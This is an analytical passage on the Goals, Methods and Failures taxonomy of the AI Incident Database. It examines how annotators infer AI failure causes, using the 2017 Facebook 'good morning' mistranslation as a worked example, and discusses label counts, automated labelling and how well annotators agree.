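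Pittaras and McGregor write the fourth step as M | I, G, M_H, T. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression reads "the methods, given the reports, the goal, the past methods and expert knowledge". The bar comes from probability theory, where it normally appears in a formula that yields a number. Pittaras and McGregor also call past incidents "informative priors". In statistics, a prior is what someone believes about a case before seeing the evidence specific to it.

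Despite this vocabulary, annotators weigh the four ingredients by judgment, without calculating a probability. To calculate one, they would need to know how common each method was among similar systems, and how likely the reports would be to read as they do if the system had used that method. The paper gives neither figure, so the notation is best read as a checklist of what to consider.

In the fifth step, "updating" H could mean keeping only the incidents that share both the goal and the method, or adding every incident that shares the method. For a translation system built on a neural network, the first reading might leave two or three incidents. The second would add incidents involving face recognition and self-driving cars, whose failures may have little to do with language. The caption of the paper's workflow diagram refers to incidents with similar "goals and methods", which slightly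 favours the first reading.

The order of the steps also matters because mistakes carry forward. If an annotator infers the wrong method in step four, then in step six they will both reason from that method and consult past incidents found through it. This risk is small when the reports name the method.

### A greeting that Facebook turned into a threat

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted on Facebook a photograph of himself with a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. According to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* (2017), Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police had received several complaints about the post, and attackers had used bulldozers before. The police arrested the man, reportedly before any officer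 who spoke Arabic had seen the caption, and released him several hours later.

The goal is easy to code. One of the passages Pittaras and McGregor select says that Facebook "wrongly translated" the post, which is enough to support the label Translation.

In their example, a search for past incidents with this goal brings up incidents 59 and 216. Incident 59 concerns Google Translate, which has to pick an English pronoun when it translates the Turkish "o", because "o" can mean he, she or it. Quartz's *Google Translate's gender bias pairs “he” with “hardworking” and “she” with “lazy”* gives examples such as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 216* page describes how the Chinese messaging app WeChat translated a Chinese term for a black foreigner as a racist slur.

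Searching for similar incidents by goal works much better here than searching by wording. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 72*, the Japanese version of the incident's page, lists three "similar" incidents that software picked by comparing texts, but none involves translation. The three are Google Photos' "gorilla" labels, biased Google image results and a security robot that ended up in a fountain.

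For the third step, Pittaras and McGregor list four topics on which experts could help: ways of representing text, designs for translation models, the problems of low-resource languages (those with few translated texts to learn from) and biases in machine learning. They give only the topics, without the facts or sources that an expert would supply, so a reader has to reconstruct much of the reasoning. The annotator ends up with five labels, two of which the reports directly support:

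| Label | Set | Stated or inferred | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Goal | Stated | Reports that Facebook mistranslated the post |
| Neural Network | Method | Stated | A report on Facebook's switch to neural machine translation |
| Distributional Learning | Method | Inferred | Expert knowledge of how such systems represent words |
| Distributional Bias | Failure cause | Inferred | Known biases of translation systems, incident 59 and a remark about Arabic dialects |
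| Limited Training Data | Failure cause | Inferred | The same remark, and the known problems of low-resource languages |

### How well the evidence supports the methods

An annotator could mark the Neural Network label as known without looking at any other incident. Alphr's *Man arrested because of a Facebook mistranslation* (2017), one of the incident's 26 reports, explains that Facebook had announced a move to neural machine translation that August, using convolutional and recurrent neural networks. (A recurrent network reads a sentence piece by piece and carries forward a summary of what it has read.)

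Expert knowledge is still useful here because the press account is slightly misleading. Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* explains that the company built the new system on a recurrent network and had launched convolutional networks only for translation from English into French and German. An annotator who relied on the news report might have added Convolutional Neural Network as a known method. That would probably have been wrong for a mistranslated Arabic post, and the broader label avoids the mistake.

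No passage in the example mentions Distributional Learning, but annotators can safely infer it because neural translation systems generally learn what words mean from the words around them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 59* page also supports the inference, since its reports include a research paper on how software that derives meanings from large collections of text picks up human biases. However, the label adds little information about this incident because it would apply to almost any neural translation system.

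### How well the evidence supports the causes

The two failure causes are much less certain, because Facebook's public apology gave no technical explanation. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager at the company, who acknowledged that its translation systems had "made an error" and said it had taken steps to address the issue. Ayan did not say what the error or the steps were.

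The main support for both causes is a remark in Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest* (2017) that Arabic's many dialects make it hard for software to translate. Other outlets made the same point. But this is a general observation about Arabic, and none of these writers had examined Facebook's training data, so their agreement adds little support.

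Better evidence comes from people who looked at the caption itself. In a comment on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, a reader who knew Arabic suggested that the man's word was more common in speech than in formal writing, and so might have been missing from Facebook's training texts. Quartz noted that Google Translate also got the phrase wrong, translating it as "become them". Because two companies' systems failed on the same phrase, a shortage of suitable examples is somewhat more likely, and a bug specific to Facebook is somewhat less likely.

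Other readers proposed different explanations. The word differs by one letter from an Arabic word for "slaughter them", and some translation systems of the time could silently swap, drop or add a letter when given an unfamiliar word. Another similar word can mean "hurt", which would fit Facebook's English version better. The software may also have picked an obscure dictionary meaning, "to attack by morning", which one commenter had never come across.

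The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the word was missing from the training data, engineers could collect more everyday Arabic. If the software confused two similar words, they might do better to change how it handles words it doesn't recognise. Facebook's engineers said the system copied an unknown word into the translation, then looked it up in a bilingual word list built from the training data. A bad match in that list could have produced the error, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

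Even the press's explanation was unreliable. Alphr passed on a claim that one letter separated the Arabic greeting from the Hebrew for "attack them", while Language Log's readers were comparing two Arabic words. The blogger found the description in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* just as puzzling, and suspected that people had misunderstood the computer's mistake. An annotator who attached such a passage to a label as a snippet would not have gained good evidence for the label.

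Both failure causes are therefore reasonable guesses, and "potential" would be the right level for them. The paper's illustration of the example leaves out the levels and comments, so it is unclear whether the causes were given that level.

### The example and the live record

The live record of incident 72 is less complete than the example in the paper. The Japanese page shows two snippets, both linked to the known goal Translation. One is the remark about dialects, and the other is a statement that AI powers all of Facebook's translations, about 4.5 billion a day. The page shows no fields for methods or failure causes. It also lacks the passage about neural machine translation, which is the best evidence for any of the method labels.

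Unlike the pages for incidents 1, 16, 151 and 253, this page has a comment. The annotator wrote that the Arabic dialect in the post was "presumably" not "represented adequately in the training data". This helps explain the failure, but it is in the comment field for the goal, so someone who looked in the comment field for failure causes could easily miss it.

Judging by the comment, Distributional Bias and Limited Training Data may also rest on a single guess. If Facebook had too few examples of the man's dialect, its data were both limited in that respect and skewed toward other kinds of Arabic. Treating the two labels as separate findings would count one assumption twice. The word "presumably" is another reason to treat both labels as potential.

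### When past incidents are a good guide

Past incidents are most useful when somebody has established how the systems worked, as is fairly well established for Incident 59. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) confirmed that Google had switched to a neural network and that its translations could reflect biases in society. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) connected such biases to the training data. Johnson was an engineer on the product, so an annotator would have good grounds for applying Neural Network and Distributional Bias to that incident.

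The shared goal makes it likely that Google and Facebook used similar technology, but it is weaker evidence that their systems failed for the same reason. Google's software had to choose a pronoun without enough information and defaulted to stereotypes, while Facebook's mistranslated a greeting whose meaning was clear to Arabic speakers.

The choice of retrieved incidents also skews the inference. Incidents 59 and 216 both involve translations that demeaned a group of people, which is partly why they made the news. Journalists rarely report a clumsy translation that offends nobody. An annotator who consults only incidents like 59 and 216 will find that bias is the usual explanation for translation failures, even if most translation errors have more ordinary causes.

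Past labels can also go out of date. Quartz reported that Facebook first relied on Microsoft's Bing for translation in 2011, finished moving to its own technology in late 2015, and completed its switch from phrase-based translation to neural networks in August 2017. The goal remained Translation through these changes. If the reports on incident 72 had not mentioned the technology, an annotator relying on translation incidents from two years earlier could have picked a method Facebook had abandoned two months before the arrest. Retrieving incidents by date as well as goal would reduce this problem, but the six steps do not include it.

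### How a guess can come to look like evidence

The problem is more serious when the past labels are guesses. Suppose the database has ten translation incidents, and seven have the method label Transformer. No report on those seven mentions a transformer, so annotators inferred the label each time. An eleventh incident comes in, again with no technical detail. The annotator retrieves the earlier ten, sees that seven are labeled Transformer, and gives the eleventh the same label for that reason. The share with that label rises from 70% to about 73% (8 of 11), although nobody has learned anything new about any translation system.

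The increase is small, but it accumulates. If annotators treat the next nine incidents the same way, the count reaches 17 of 20, or 85%. If they had applied the label in proportion to its original share, about seven of the ten new incidents would have it and the overall figure would have stayed at 70%. Annotators decide one incident at a time, and the most common label may well be the best guess for any single incident, but repeating that guess can make the total misleading.

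Past incidents are still useful to annotators, because an informed guess is better than a blank field for someone who wants to know what probably went wrong in the eleventh case. But an analyst would be mistaken to count that guess as another observation of how translation systems work.

The fifth step can create the same problem for the links between methods and causes. Suppose an annotator looks up past incidents labelled Transformer, finds that most are also labelled Distributional Bias, and applies that cause to the new incident. A researcher might later find that the two labels often occur together and conclude that transformers are especially prone to bias. Part of that pattern would come from the annotators' search procedure.

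This problem mostly doesn't affect the method labels in incident 72, because a report names neural networks and Distributional Learning follows from general knowledge. The failure causes are more vulnerable to it. The pages for incidents 59 and 216 list GMF among the taxonomies applied but show none of its fields, so readers cannot check there which causes an annotator would have found or whether any evidence supported them.

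### Do the safeguards help?

The two levels, known and potential, are the most useful protection. If the annotators in the invented example marked Transformer as potential each time, an analyst who counted only known labels would exclude all of those guesses. However, an annotator needs only to be almost certain to mark a label as known, and could easily become that certain after seeing Transformer's share climb to 85%. The annotator could then put an inferred label in the field that analysts trust most, without any new facts about the system.

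Readers can use snippets to check whether an annotator inferred a label. The passage on Facebook's switch to neural machine translation names the technique, so the Neural Network label does not depend on other incidents. If no snippet for a method label names a technique, the annotator probably inferred the label. This check works less well for failure causes, because reports seldom state them.

An annotator can write in a comment that a label rests on incidents 59 and 216. According to the AI Incident Database, retrieval also brings up the snippets and reasoning attached to past labels, so a careful annotator could check whether seven matching labels each have their own evidence or all repeat one assumption. But GMF has no separate field for the incidents an annotator consulted, so if an editor later corrected the labels on incident 59, nothing in the fields would flag incident 72 for review.

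Pittaras and McGregor planned to open the annotation tools to small, selected groups first, then gradually to larger ones. Moderators would screen out spam and check that snippets were relevant and labels precise, and a wiki-like system of community trust would help control quality. These measures should catch careless or malicious work, but they would do little about a careful annotator who follows all six steps and copies an earlier guess.

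Two other plans for the taxonomy could strengthen the loop. One was to show new annotators the labels that people with different expertise had assigned, which would help them consider more possibilities but make their judgments less independent. The other was to use machine learning to recommend labels, if that proved possible. Software trained on the existing labels would tend to suggest whichever label was already common for a given goal, faster than people could check the evidence.

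A fairly easy remedy would be to record whether each label comes from a report, the developer or similar incidents, and to show annotators a separate count for each source in steps two and five. In the invented example, the annotator of the eleventh incident would have seen that 7 of the 10 past incidents had the label Transformer, but that no report or developer had confirmed it for any of them.

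## How much has been coded and what the counts show

The share of incidents in the database coded with GMF roughly doubled, to about a quarter, and has probably fallen since. In their 2023 workshop paper, Pittaras and McGregor reported 41 coded incidents, or 12.40% of the database, which implies a total of about 331 at the time. By September 2024, according to Paeth and colleagues, annotators had coded 188 of more than 750 incidents, or about 25%. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy covered slightly more, at 214.

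Nobody seems to have published a later total. The AI Incident Database's GMF page shows how many incidents have each label but not the total number of labelled incidents, so getting the current figure means downloading the database and counting the records. Meanwhile, the database has roughly doubled in size. It held 1,366 incidents in March 2026 and 1,505 on 17 June, the date of the copy used in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how interactions between people and AI agents go wrong.

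If annotators had coded nothing after September 2024, coverage would have been 13.8% in March 2026 and 12.5% in June, almost exactly its starting level. To keep coverage at a quarter, they would have had to double the number of incidents they had coded by September 2024. The label counts from July 2026 are consistent with a total of 188 coded incidents, but also with a considerably larger total.

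### The first 41 incidents

Researchers and engineers with PhD-level knowledge of machine learning or AI safety coded the first batch of incidents. Pittaras and McGregor call these incidents "representative" in one place and the "first" 12% of the database in another, and they don't explain how they chose them. If they mostly took low-numbered incidents, the batch would have leaned toward well-publicised early cases, such as those involving YouTube Kids and Google Photos.

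Annotators marked 48.68% of the labels as known and 51.32% as potential. The paper doesn't give the number of labels, but it can be estimated from the averages. Each incident has an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, or 7.41 labels, which makes about 304 labels across the 41 incidents. Of these, about 148 would be known and 156 potential. The published averages are rounded, so the true total could differ by a label or two.

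Pittaras and McGregor describe the split between known and potential labels as approximately even and attribute the uncertainty to the lack of technical information in reports. The even split probably overstates how much the annotators knew about the technology. By the same reconstruction, the batch had about 49 goals, 100 methods and 155 failure causes. Annotators nearly always know the goal. If all 49 goals were known, then only 99 of the 255 labels for methods and causes (39%) were known, and the rest were potential.

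### What it would take to code the rest

If the number of coded incidents is still 188, then 1,317 were uncoded in June 2026. Annotators took 3 to 5 minutes per incident when suitable labels existed, and at that rate one person could code the rest in about 66 to 110 hours. They took 20 to 30 minutes when they also had to create labels, and at that rate the work would take about 440 to 660 hours. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 incidents added from May to July. Coding those would take about 7 to 12 hours at the faster rate and 49 to 74 at the slower one.

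The largest of these figures is only about four months of full-time work, so time alone may not explain the gap. But people with the right expertise are expensive, and the database has few staff. The faster rate also looks optimistic for careful work. An incident has about four reports on average, so that rate leaves roughly a minute for each, not counting the time needed to look up past incidents or write a comment.

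Pittaras and McGregor were preparing to apply the taxonomy to the whole database and to new incidents as they were added, using an interface that would suggest labels and highlight useful passages. They planned for members of the public to code incidents and help develop the labels. They also wanted contributors from philosophy, ethics, AI governance and human factors, because the first batch reflected only the perspective of machine learning engineers.

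It is unclear how much coding the community has done. The GMF page still describes coding as a community activity, but in July 2026 the only people it named were Pittaras and McGregor. There may be other annotators whom the page doesn't credit, though the coverage figures give little evidence that there are many.

The AI Incident Database's May 2025 policy on new taxonomies may reflect this experience. The database now prefers taxonomies that their creators have already applied "across the applicable incidents" and will continue to apply to new ones. GMF would have struggled to meet the preference for existing coverage as a new proposal, although "applicable" means that a taxonomy of technical failures need not cover incidents that had none.

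### Labels applied by a language model

Automation has helped the MIT categories cover more incidents than GMF. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed 988 incidents labeled with the main cause of the risk (AI in 699, humans in 281 and "other" in 8), about five times the last published total for GMF.

Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, built the tool that assigns these labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the tool sends each incident's reports to Claude Sonnet, a large language model from Anthropic. In a first request, the model summarises the incident, identifies the harms and picks the MIT categories. In a second, it rates the severity of each harm using only a structured description, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The tool also stores a short justification for each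 decision and rates whether the reports contained enough information.

Mylius wanted to handle a growing number of incidents and to reclassify old ones whenever a taxonomy changed. Reclassification would help GMF in particular, because a program could recheck older incidents each time annotators added a label.

The tool's accuracy is still somewhat uncertain. In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. That figure doesn't measure how well the tool assigns causes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which publishes the labels in a tracker, now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two human experts, and an article on this is forthcoming. In November 2026, however, the initiative still noted on its *How is AI harming us?* page that nobody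 had completed a systematic validation study. By then the tracker covered 1,600 incidents.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes the database's taxonomy fields as underused, with most entries containing only core facts such as a title and date. That description is much more accurate for GMF than for the MIT categories.

The tracker also lists possible causes that the model identified for each incident, which makes it similar to GMF. A language model can apply broad technical knowledge to a news story, much as an expert annotator would. But both rely on the same stories, and if no journalist described the training data, any description of it is a guess, whether it comes from the annotator or the model. Automation could therefore fill in most of the missing records fairly quickly without making the causes much more certain.

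### The most common labels

The GMF page shows up to five labels for each field. These were the counts in July 2026:

| Set | Level | Most common labels, with number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Known | Autonomous Driving 37, Face Recognition 24, Chatbot 18, Content Recommendation 16, Automated Content Curation 15 |
| Goal | Potential | Code Generation 1, Voice Generation 1, Image Tagging 1 |
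| Method | Known | Visual Object Detection 74, Image Segmentation 50, Convolutional Neural Network 47, Face Detection 36, Distributional Learning 26 |
| Method | Potential | Convolutional Neural Network 39, Transformer 33, Regression 24, Visual Object Detection 22, Conditional Logic 20 |
| Failure cause | Known | Generalization Failure 68, Unsafe Exposure or Access 47, Lack of Transparency 42, Distributional Bias 39, Misinformation Generation Hazard 36 |
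| Failure cause | Potential | Limited Dataset 26, Distributional Bias 25, Generalization Failure 24, Incomplete Data Attribute Capture 20, Underfitting 15 |

The counts for goals support Pittaras and McGregor's claim that outsiders nearly always know what a system was for. The page has room for five potential goals but shows only three, with one incident each, so these are presumably all there are. The five most common known goals add up to 110 labels, which means at least 97% of goal labels are known.

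Many of the coded incidents involve cameras. Driving and face recognition are the two most common goals, and four of the five most common known methods normally process images. These methods tend to occur together, because a single self-driving car could use object detection, segmentation and a convolutional network. The counts of 74, 50 and 47 therefore probably include many of the same cars.

### Visible behaviour and hidden faults

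The list of known failure causes has labels such as Misinformation Generation Hazard, which describes something a user could see, while the list of potential causes has more faults in the data or the training, such as Limited Dataset and Underfitting.

In *Why We Need to Know More*, a comparison of ways to document AI incidents, Turri and Dzombak draw a distinction that helps test this impression. "Phenotypical" categories record observable characteristics, while "genotypical" ones record underlying factors. The terms come from biology, where an organism's phenotype is its observable traits and its genotype is its genes. Turri and Dzombak warn that taxonomies often rely too heavily on phenotypical categories, which oversimplifies the data and makes the underlying factors hard to identify.

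The two lists contain eight different failure causes. The page doesn't define them, but judging by their names, four are mainly observable and four mainly underlying. The page gives both counts for only two of the eight. A cause missing from either list can have no more incidents there than the fifth label on that list, which has 36 on the known list and 15 on the potential list.

| Failure cause | Type | Known | Potential | Share known |
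|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | Observable | 47 | At most 15 | At least 76% |
| Generalization Failure | Observable | 68 | 24 | 74% |
| Lack of Transparency | Observable | 42 | At most 15 | At least 74% |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | Observable | 36 | At most 15 | At least 71% |
| Underfitting | Underlying | At most 36 | 15 | At most 71% |
| Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | Underlying | At most 36 | 20 | At most 64% |
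| Distributional Bias | Underlying | 39 | 25 | 61% |
| Limited Dataset | Underlying | At most 36 | 26 | At most 58% |

The pattern holds for all eight. Annotators were almost certain at least 71% of the time when they applied an observable label, and at most 71% of the time when they applied an underlying one. The result depends on how the labels are sorted, and Generalization Failure is the most debatable case. A witness can see a system mishandle an unusual input, but only its developers can confirm that it did better on its training data. If this label counts as underlying, it is a clear exception.

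Methods show a similar pattern. Visual Object Detection is known in 77% of its uses and Convolutional Neural Network in 55%, while Transformer is known in at most 44%. It is obvious that a self-driving car has to detect objects, but not which type of network it uses to do so.

Researchers who count only known labels will therefore get a list weighted toward descriptions of how systems failed. Generalization Failure may be the most common known cause partly because it is one of the easiest to recognise from outside. Engineers need the underlying causes to know what to repair, but the annotators were less often sure of those. Turri and Dzombak suggest that finding them may require information on a system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, or its model weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). News reports almost never contain this information.

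Wang and colleagues ran into the same limit when they classified incidents involving AI agents. They wanted to record details such as whether an agent needed approval before it acted, but reports did not document these consistently enough, so they settled for two broad levels of autonomy.

### How common is Distributional Bias?

Distributional Bias is listed as a known cause in 39 incidents and as a potential cause in 25. Some incidents may appear in both fields, so the combined count is between 39 and 64. The page's totals don't show the overlap, so a researcher would have to compare the incident numbers in the two fields.

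The choice of denominator matters much more. Dividing by the closest available total for the whole database, 1,505 incidents in June 2026, gives a range of 2.6% to 4.3%, but this treats every uncoded incident as free of bias. It would be better to divide by the number of coded incidents, but the last published figure, 188, is almost two years older than the label counts. Using it gives 21% to 34%, which is too high if annotators have coded more incidents since.

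Neither range shows how common Distributional Bias is in the whole database. If annotators coded the remaining 1,317 incidents and never found it, the known share would be 2.6%. If they found it every time, the combined share would be about 92%. Both extremes are implausible, but a researcher needs some reason to think the coded incidents resemble the others before narrowing the range.

The incidents coded in GMF probably don't closely resemble those being reported now. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. In GMF's data, no goal of this kind is among the five most common, so each can be the known goal of at most 15 incidents. Much of the growth in reported incidents since 2022 has come from deepfakes and other deliberate misuse, and the GMF counts include little of this growth.

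### Why the counts are not failure rates

Even complete coding would not produce failure rates. The 24 incidents with the goal Face Recognition do not show whether face recognition fails more often than translation, because nobody has counted how many times people used each. *The Agent Incident Registry* acknowledges the same limit for its catalogue of 487 records and does not estimate how often agents fail.

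The registry also shows how much a catalogue's percentages can depend on its sources. Among records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, 24% involved actual harm. When the researchers excluded records from the ten websites that had supplied the most, the share rose to 40%, because many of the excluded records were demonstrations by security researchers in which nobody was hurt.

The AIID depends mostly on journalists, who choose stories for their news value, and on whatever its contributors find. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title in the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. The AIID had 16 and AIAAIC had 20, but only six were in both. Annotators who applied GMF to AIAAIC's incidents could easily find a different set of common failures.

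Editors' interests also affect the counts. After seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, and at least a dozen of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 came from Kosovo. Atherton cautions against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country. If annotators coded that batch, the counts for labels related to synthetic video would jump partly because of his search.

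Two features of GMF also distort the counts. Annotators can give an incident several labels from one set, so the percentages in a set can add up to well over 100%. The labels for the five most common known methods total 233, more than the 188 incidents in the last published count. Annotators also consult past labels when they infer new ones, so some labels may be common partly because they were common already.

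The counts are safer to use as an index of incidents than as an estimate of failure rates. A team working on face recognition, for example, can find 24 earlier incidents to read.

### Who has used the data

The GMF page shows counts for only one label at a time. A researcher could use the downloadable database to tabulate methods against failure causes and see, for instance, whether incidents involving transformers have different causes from those involving convolutional networks. No published study appears to have done this.

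The counts would be small, so changing a few labels could noticeably change the shares. If 6 of the 24 face recognition incidents and 7 of the 18 chatbot incidents had a given cause, the shares would be 25% and 39%. If an annotator removed the label from two of those 7 chatbot incidents, the chatbot share would fall to 28%.

Researchers who study the database's incidents have tended to make their own categories. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) identifies 14 failure modes in 499 incidents from two databases. It extends an existing taxonomy of engineering failures in AI systems because many of the incidents involved the way people used the system. Wang and colleagues derived 12 failure modes in interactions between people and agents from 695 incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC. Both teams needed another scheme because GMF did not fit their questions or cover all their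 incidents.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) deals with the shortage of technical detail differently. It analyses all 962 incidents then in the database, and their 4,743 reports, as evidence of how companies and other parts of society respond to harm. News coverage is much better evidence of these responses than of the cause of a software failure.

In 2024, according to Paeth and colleagues, the database used GMF for a feature called Risk Checklists. Users could select an AI system's goals, methods and possible failures and retrieve matching incidents to illustrate its risks. For example, a company planning a translation app might have selected Translation and found the mistranslated Facebook greeting.

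The Risk Checklists feature seems to have been retired, or at least hidden. It is in the menu of an older copy of the AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow* page, and in that of a preview build that includes the May 2025 taxonomy policy. By July 2026 it was gone from the live site's menu. In late November, the database's *Apps and Summaries* page did not list it either, although it still listed charts for CSET's taxonomy. People can still filter incidents by GMF label in the main search tool.

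The database's staff are still pursuing the idea behind the checklists. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes linking past incidents to AI systems now in use, early enough to act on the risk. GMF's goal labels would suit this task better than its failure causes, since annotators are almost always sure of the goal.

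## Disagreement between annotators

The reliability of GMF's failure causes depends partly on whether two annotators would choose the same causes for the same incident. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this. Pittaras and McGregor mention agreement only as a requirement the maintainers could set for later, research-grade versions of the data, and they suggest no minimum. Neither the AI Incident Database's GMF page nor the 2024 review by Paeth and colleagues contains an agreement figure. The database's policy on new taxonomies states a strong preference for "peer review or academic validation" but does not require a test of agreement.

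Outsiders can explain how GMF annotators could disagree, but they would struggle to work out from the public pages how often they do. They would need at least two independent sets of labels for the same incidents, but the AI Incident Database lists only one GMF taxonomy, and none of its 18 fields identifies the annotator. The downloadable database may contain more information.

### Does disagreement mean that a system is opaque?

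Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement as useful information. In their view, annotators disagree a lot about an incident because the system and the causes of its failure are "opaque, ambiguous and generally hard to diagnose". If so, researchers could use disagreement to find the incidents that most need investigation.

This is plausible for the mistranslated Facebook greeting, which had several possible explanations. A technical account from the company would probably have shown which one was correct.

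Annotators can also disagree when the cause is fairly clear. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) explain in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, which delayed its recognition of the victim. Two annotators who accept this explanation could still choose different labels, because some, such as Generalization Failure and Limited Dataset, overlap. Their disagreement would reflect a problem with the list of labels rather than difficulty understanding the car.

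Annotators may also draw the line between "known" and "potential" in different places. Suppose two experts both think there is an 85% chance that a chatbot uses a transformer. One considers this almost certain and records it as "known", while the other considers it only probable and records it as "potential".

Differences in expertise can also cause disagreement. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different taxonomy, for security incidents in which someone attacks an AI system. When three of its authors coded the same incidents, they disagreed most about how to classify the harm, a subject on which two of them had much less background than the third. Similarly, a computer vision engineer might quickly recognise a failure that puzzles a specialist in language models. Pittaras and McGregor could fairly reply that a system is opaque only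 relative to what annotators know, but then choosing better-suited annotators might remove the disagreement without anyone learning more about the incident.

Annotators may agree about an incident without understanding it. GMF's first annotators had similar training, and people with similar training may make the same guess when they have little evidence. New annotators may also copy other people's labels, which Pittaras and McGregor planned to show them.

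This plan would also weaken the signal that Pittaras and McGregor hoped to use. An opaque incident would look well understood once later annotators had accepted the first annotator's guess. A simple solution would be for annotators to submit their labels before they see anyone else's. They could then revise their labels, and the database could keep both versions.

Disagreement between annotators is a good reason to re-examine an incident. But it is weak evidence of opacity until someone has ruled out overlapping labels and different standards of certainty as the cause.

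### What CSET found on the same database

CSET's team has described its disagreements in more detail, although it does not seem to have published a figure either. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm, such as bias, than about tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss. The annotators identified death more consistently than any other harm.

Hoffmann and Frase give incident 80 as one example. An automated camera at a Scottish football match in October 2020 kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the action. Some people would consider this an inconvenience, they point out, while others would argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Opacity cannot explain the disagreement, because the camera's behaviour is not in doubt.

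An engineer with access to the camera's model and training data could probably find out why it confused the two objects, but no technical evidence would settle whether a disappointed fan had suffered harm. Pittaras and McGregor's explanation therefore probably fits disagreements about GMF's failure causes better than it would fit disagreements about CSET's harms.

According to Paeth and colleagues, CSET reduced the variation between its annotators by repeatedly revising its definitions, examples and procedures. It also added questions about the setting of each incident to focus annotators on the essential details. Some variation remained, partly because annotators brought different cultural and personal experiences to the work.

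The team also gave up on separating harms that happened from harms that could have happened, because it could not do so reliably. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the line was unclear for intangible harms and that the reports often lacked the necessary detail. Outsiders can rarely tell Underfitting from Generalization Failure, so GMF's maintainers could similarly offer one broader label for cases where the evidence fits both.

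CSET's instructions leave less room for guesswork than GMF's. On the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page, CSET instructs annotators not to record discrimination "based on expectation alone" and to enter "unclear" if they lack the information to describe the AI's methods. GMF annotators often have to infer methods and causes from what they would expect of a similar system. They would probably disagree more about these technical details than CSET annotators would, even if the two taxonomies' definitions were equally good.

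Detailed instructions can also contain mistakes. One CSET question is whether developers or researchers tested a system in operational conditions. Its definition gives both "yes" and "no" as the correct answer for tests in controlled conditions. This is presumably a copying error, but it could lead two careful annotators to give opposite answers.

CSET's procedure makes disagreement easier to study. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, two annotators classified each incident independently, and the team then reviewed the classifications and spot-checked a random selection before publication. The database also has separate taxonomy pages for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and a page for annotator 3.

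If these separate records preserve annotators' answers from before the review, a researcher could use them to calculate agreement. They should provide plenty of material, since CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when it stopped. The public site has no comparable pages for individual GMF annotators.

### An invented example

Suppose that a self-driving car fails to brake for a pedestrian at dusk, and that two annotators independently assign these failure causes:

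| Failure cause | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional Bias | Known | Not applied |
| Limited Dataset | Potential | Known |
| Generalization Failure | Not applied | Potential |

The annotators used three labels between them and have one in common, Limited Dataset. The Jaccard index, a common measure of agreement, divides the number of labels that both annotators applied by the number that at least one of them applied. Here it is 1/3, or about 0.33. If the level has to match as well, the score is 0, because A marked Limited Dataset as potential and B marked it as known.

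Neither score is quite right. The stricter one ignores the fact that both annotators think a limited dataset probably contributed, while the looser one ignores B's greater certainty. An analyst could give partial credit by counting a known label as 1, a potential label as some smaller number *w*, and a missing label as 0. For each label, the analyst takes the lower of the two annotators' values and the higher one, then divides the sum of the lower values by the sum of the higher ones:

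(0 + *w* + 0) / (1 + 1 + *w*) = *w* / (2 + *w*)

The score is 0.2 if *w* is 0.5 and about 0.29 if *w* is 0.8, so the analyst should report the result for several values of *w*.

All of these scores could understate the annotators' agreement, because A's Distributional Bias and B's Limited Dataset may describe the same shortage of dusk images. Readers might be able to tell this from the annotators' discussion comments, but not from the labels alone.

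Bieringer and colleagues used the Jaccard index for their security taxonomy because its tags were open, as GMF's are. Three coders tagged five incidents, and their agreement scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. This suggests that people can apply open tags fairly consistently. However, all three coders had helped create the taxonomy, and five incidents is a very small sample. The paper also gives only one score per incident, so strong agreement on easy questions could have hidden weaker agreement on hard ones.

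The same team found that ChatGPT agreed less well with the human coders, at around 0.55. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a new test might well give a higher score.

### Why percent agreement misleads

The most familiar measure is percent agreement. An analyst would treat each label as a yes-or-no question and count how often the annotators gave the same answer. If GMF had 50 failure causes, A and B would agree on 48 of them, the one they both applied and the 47 that neither did, for a score of 96%.

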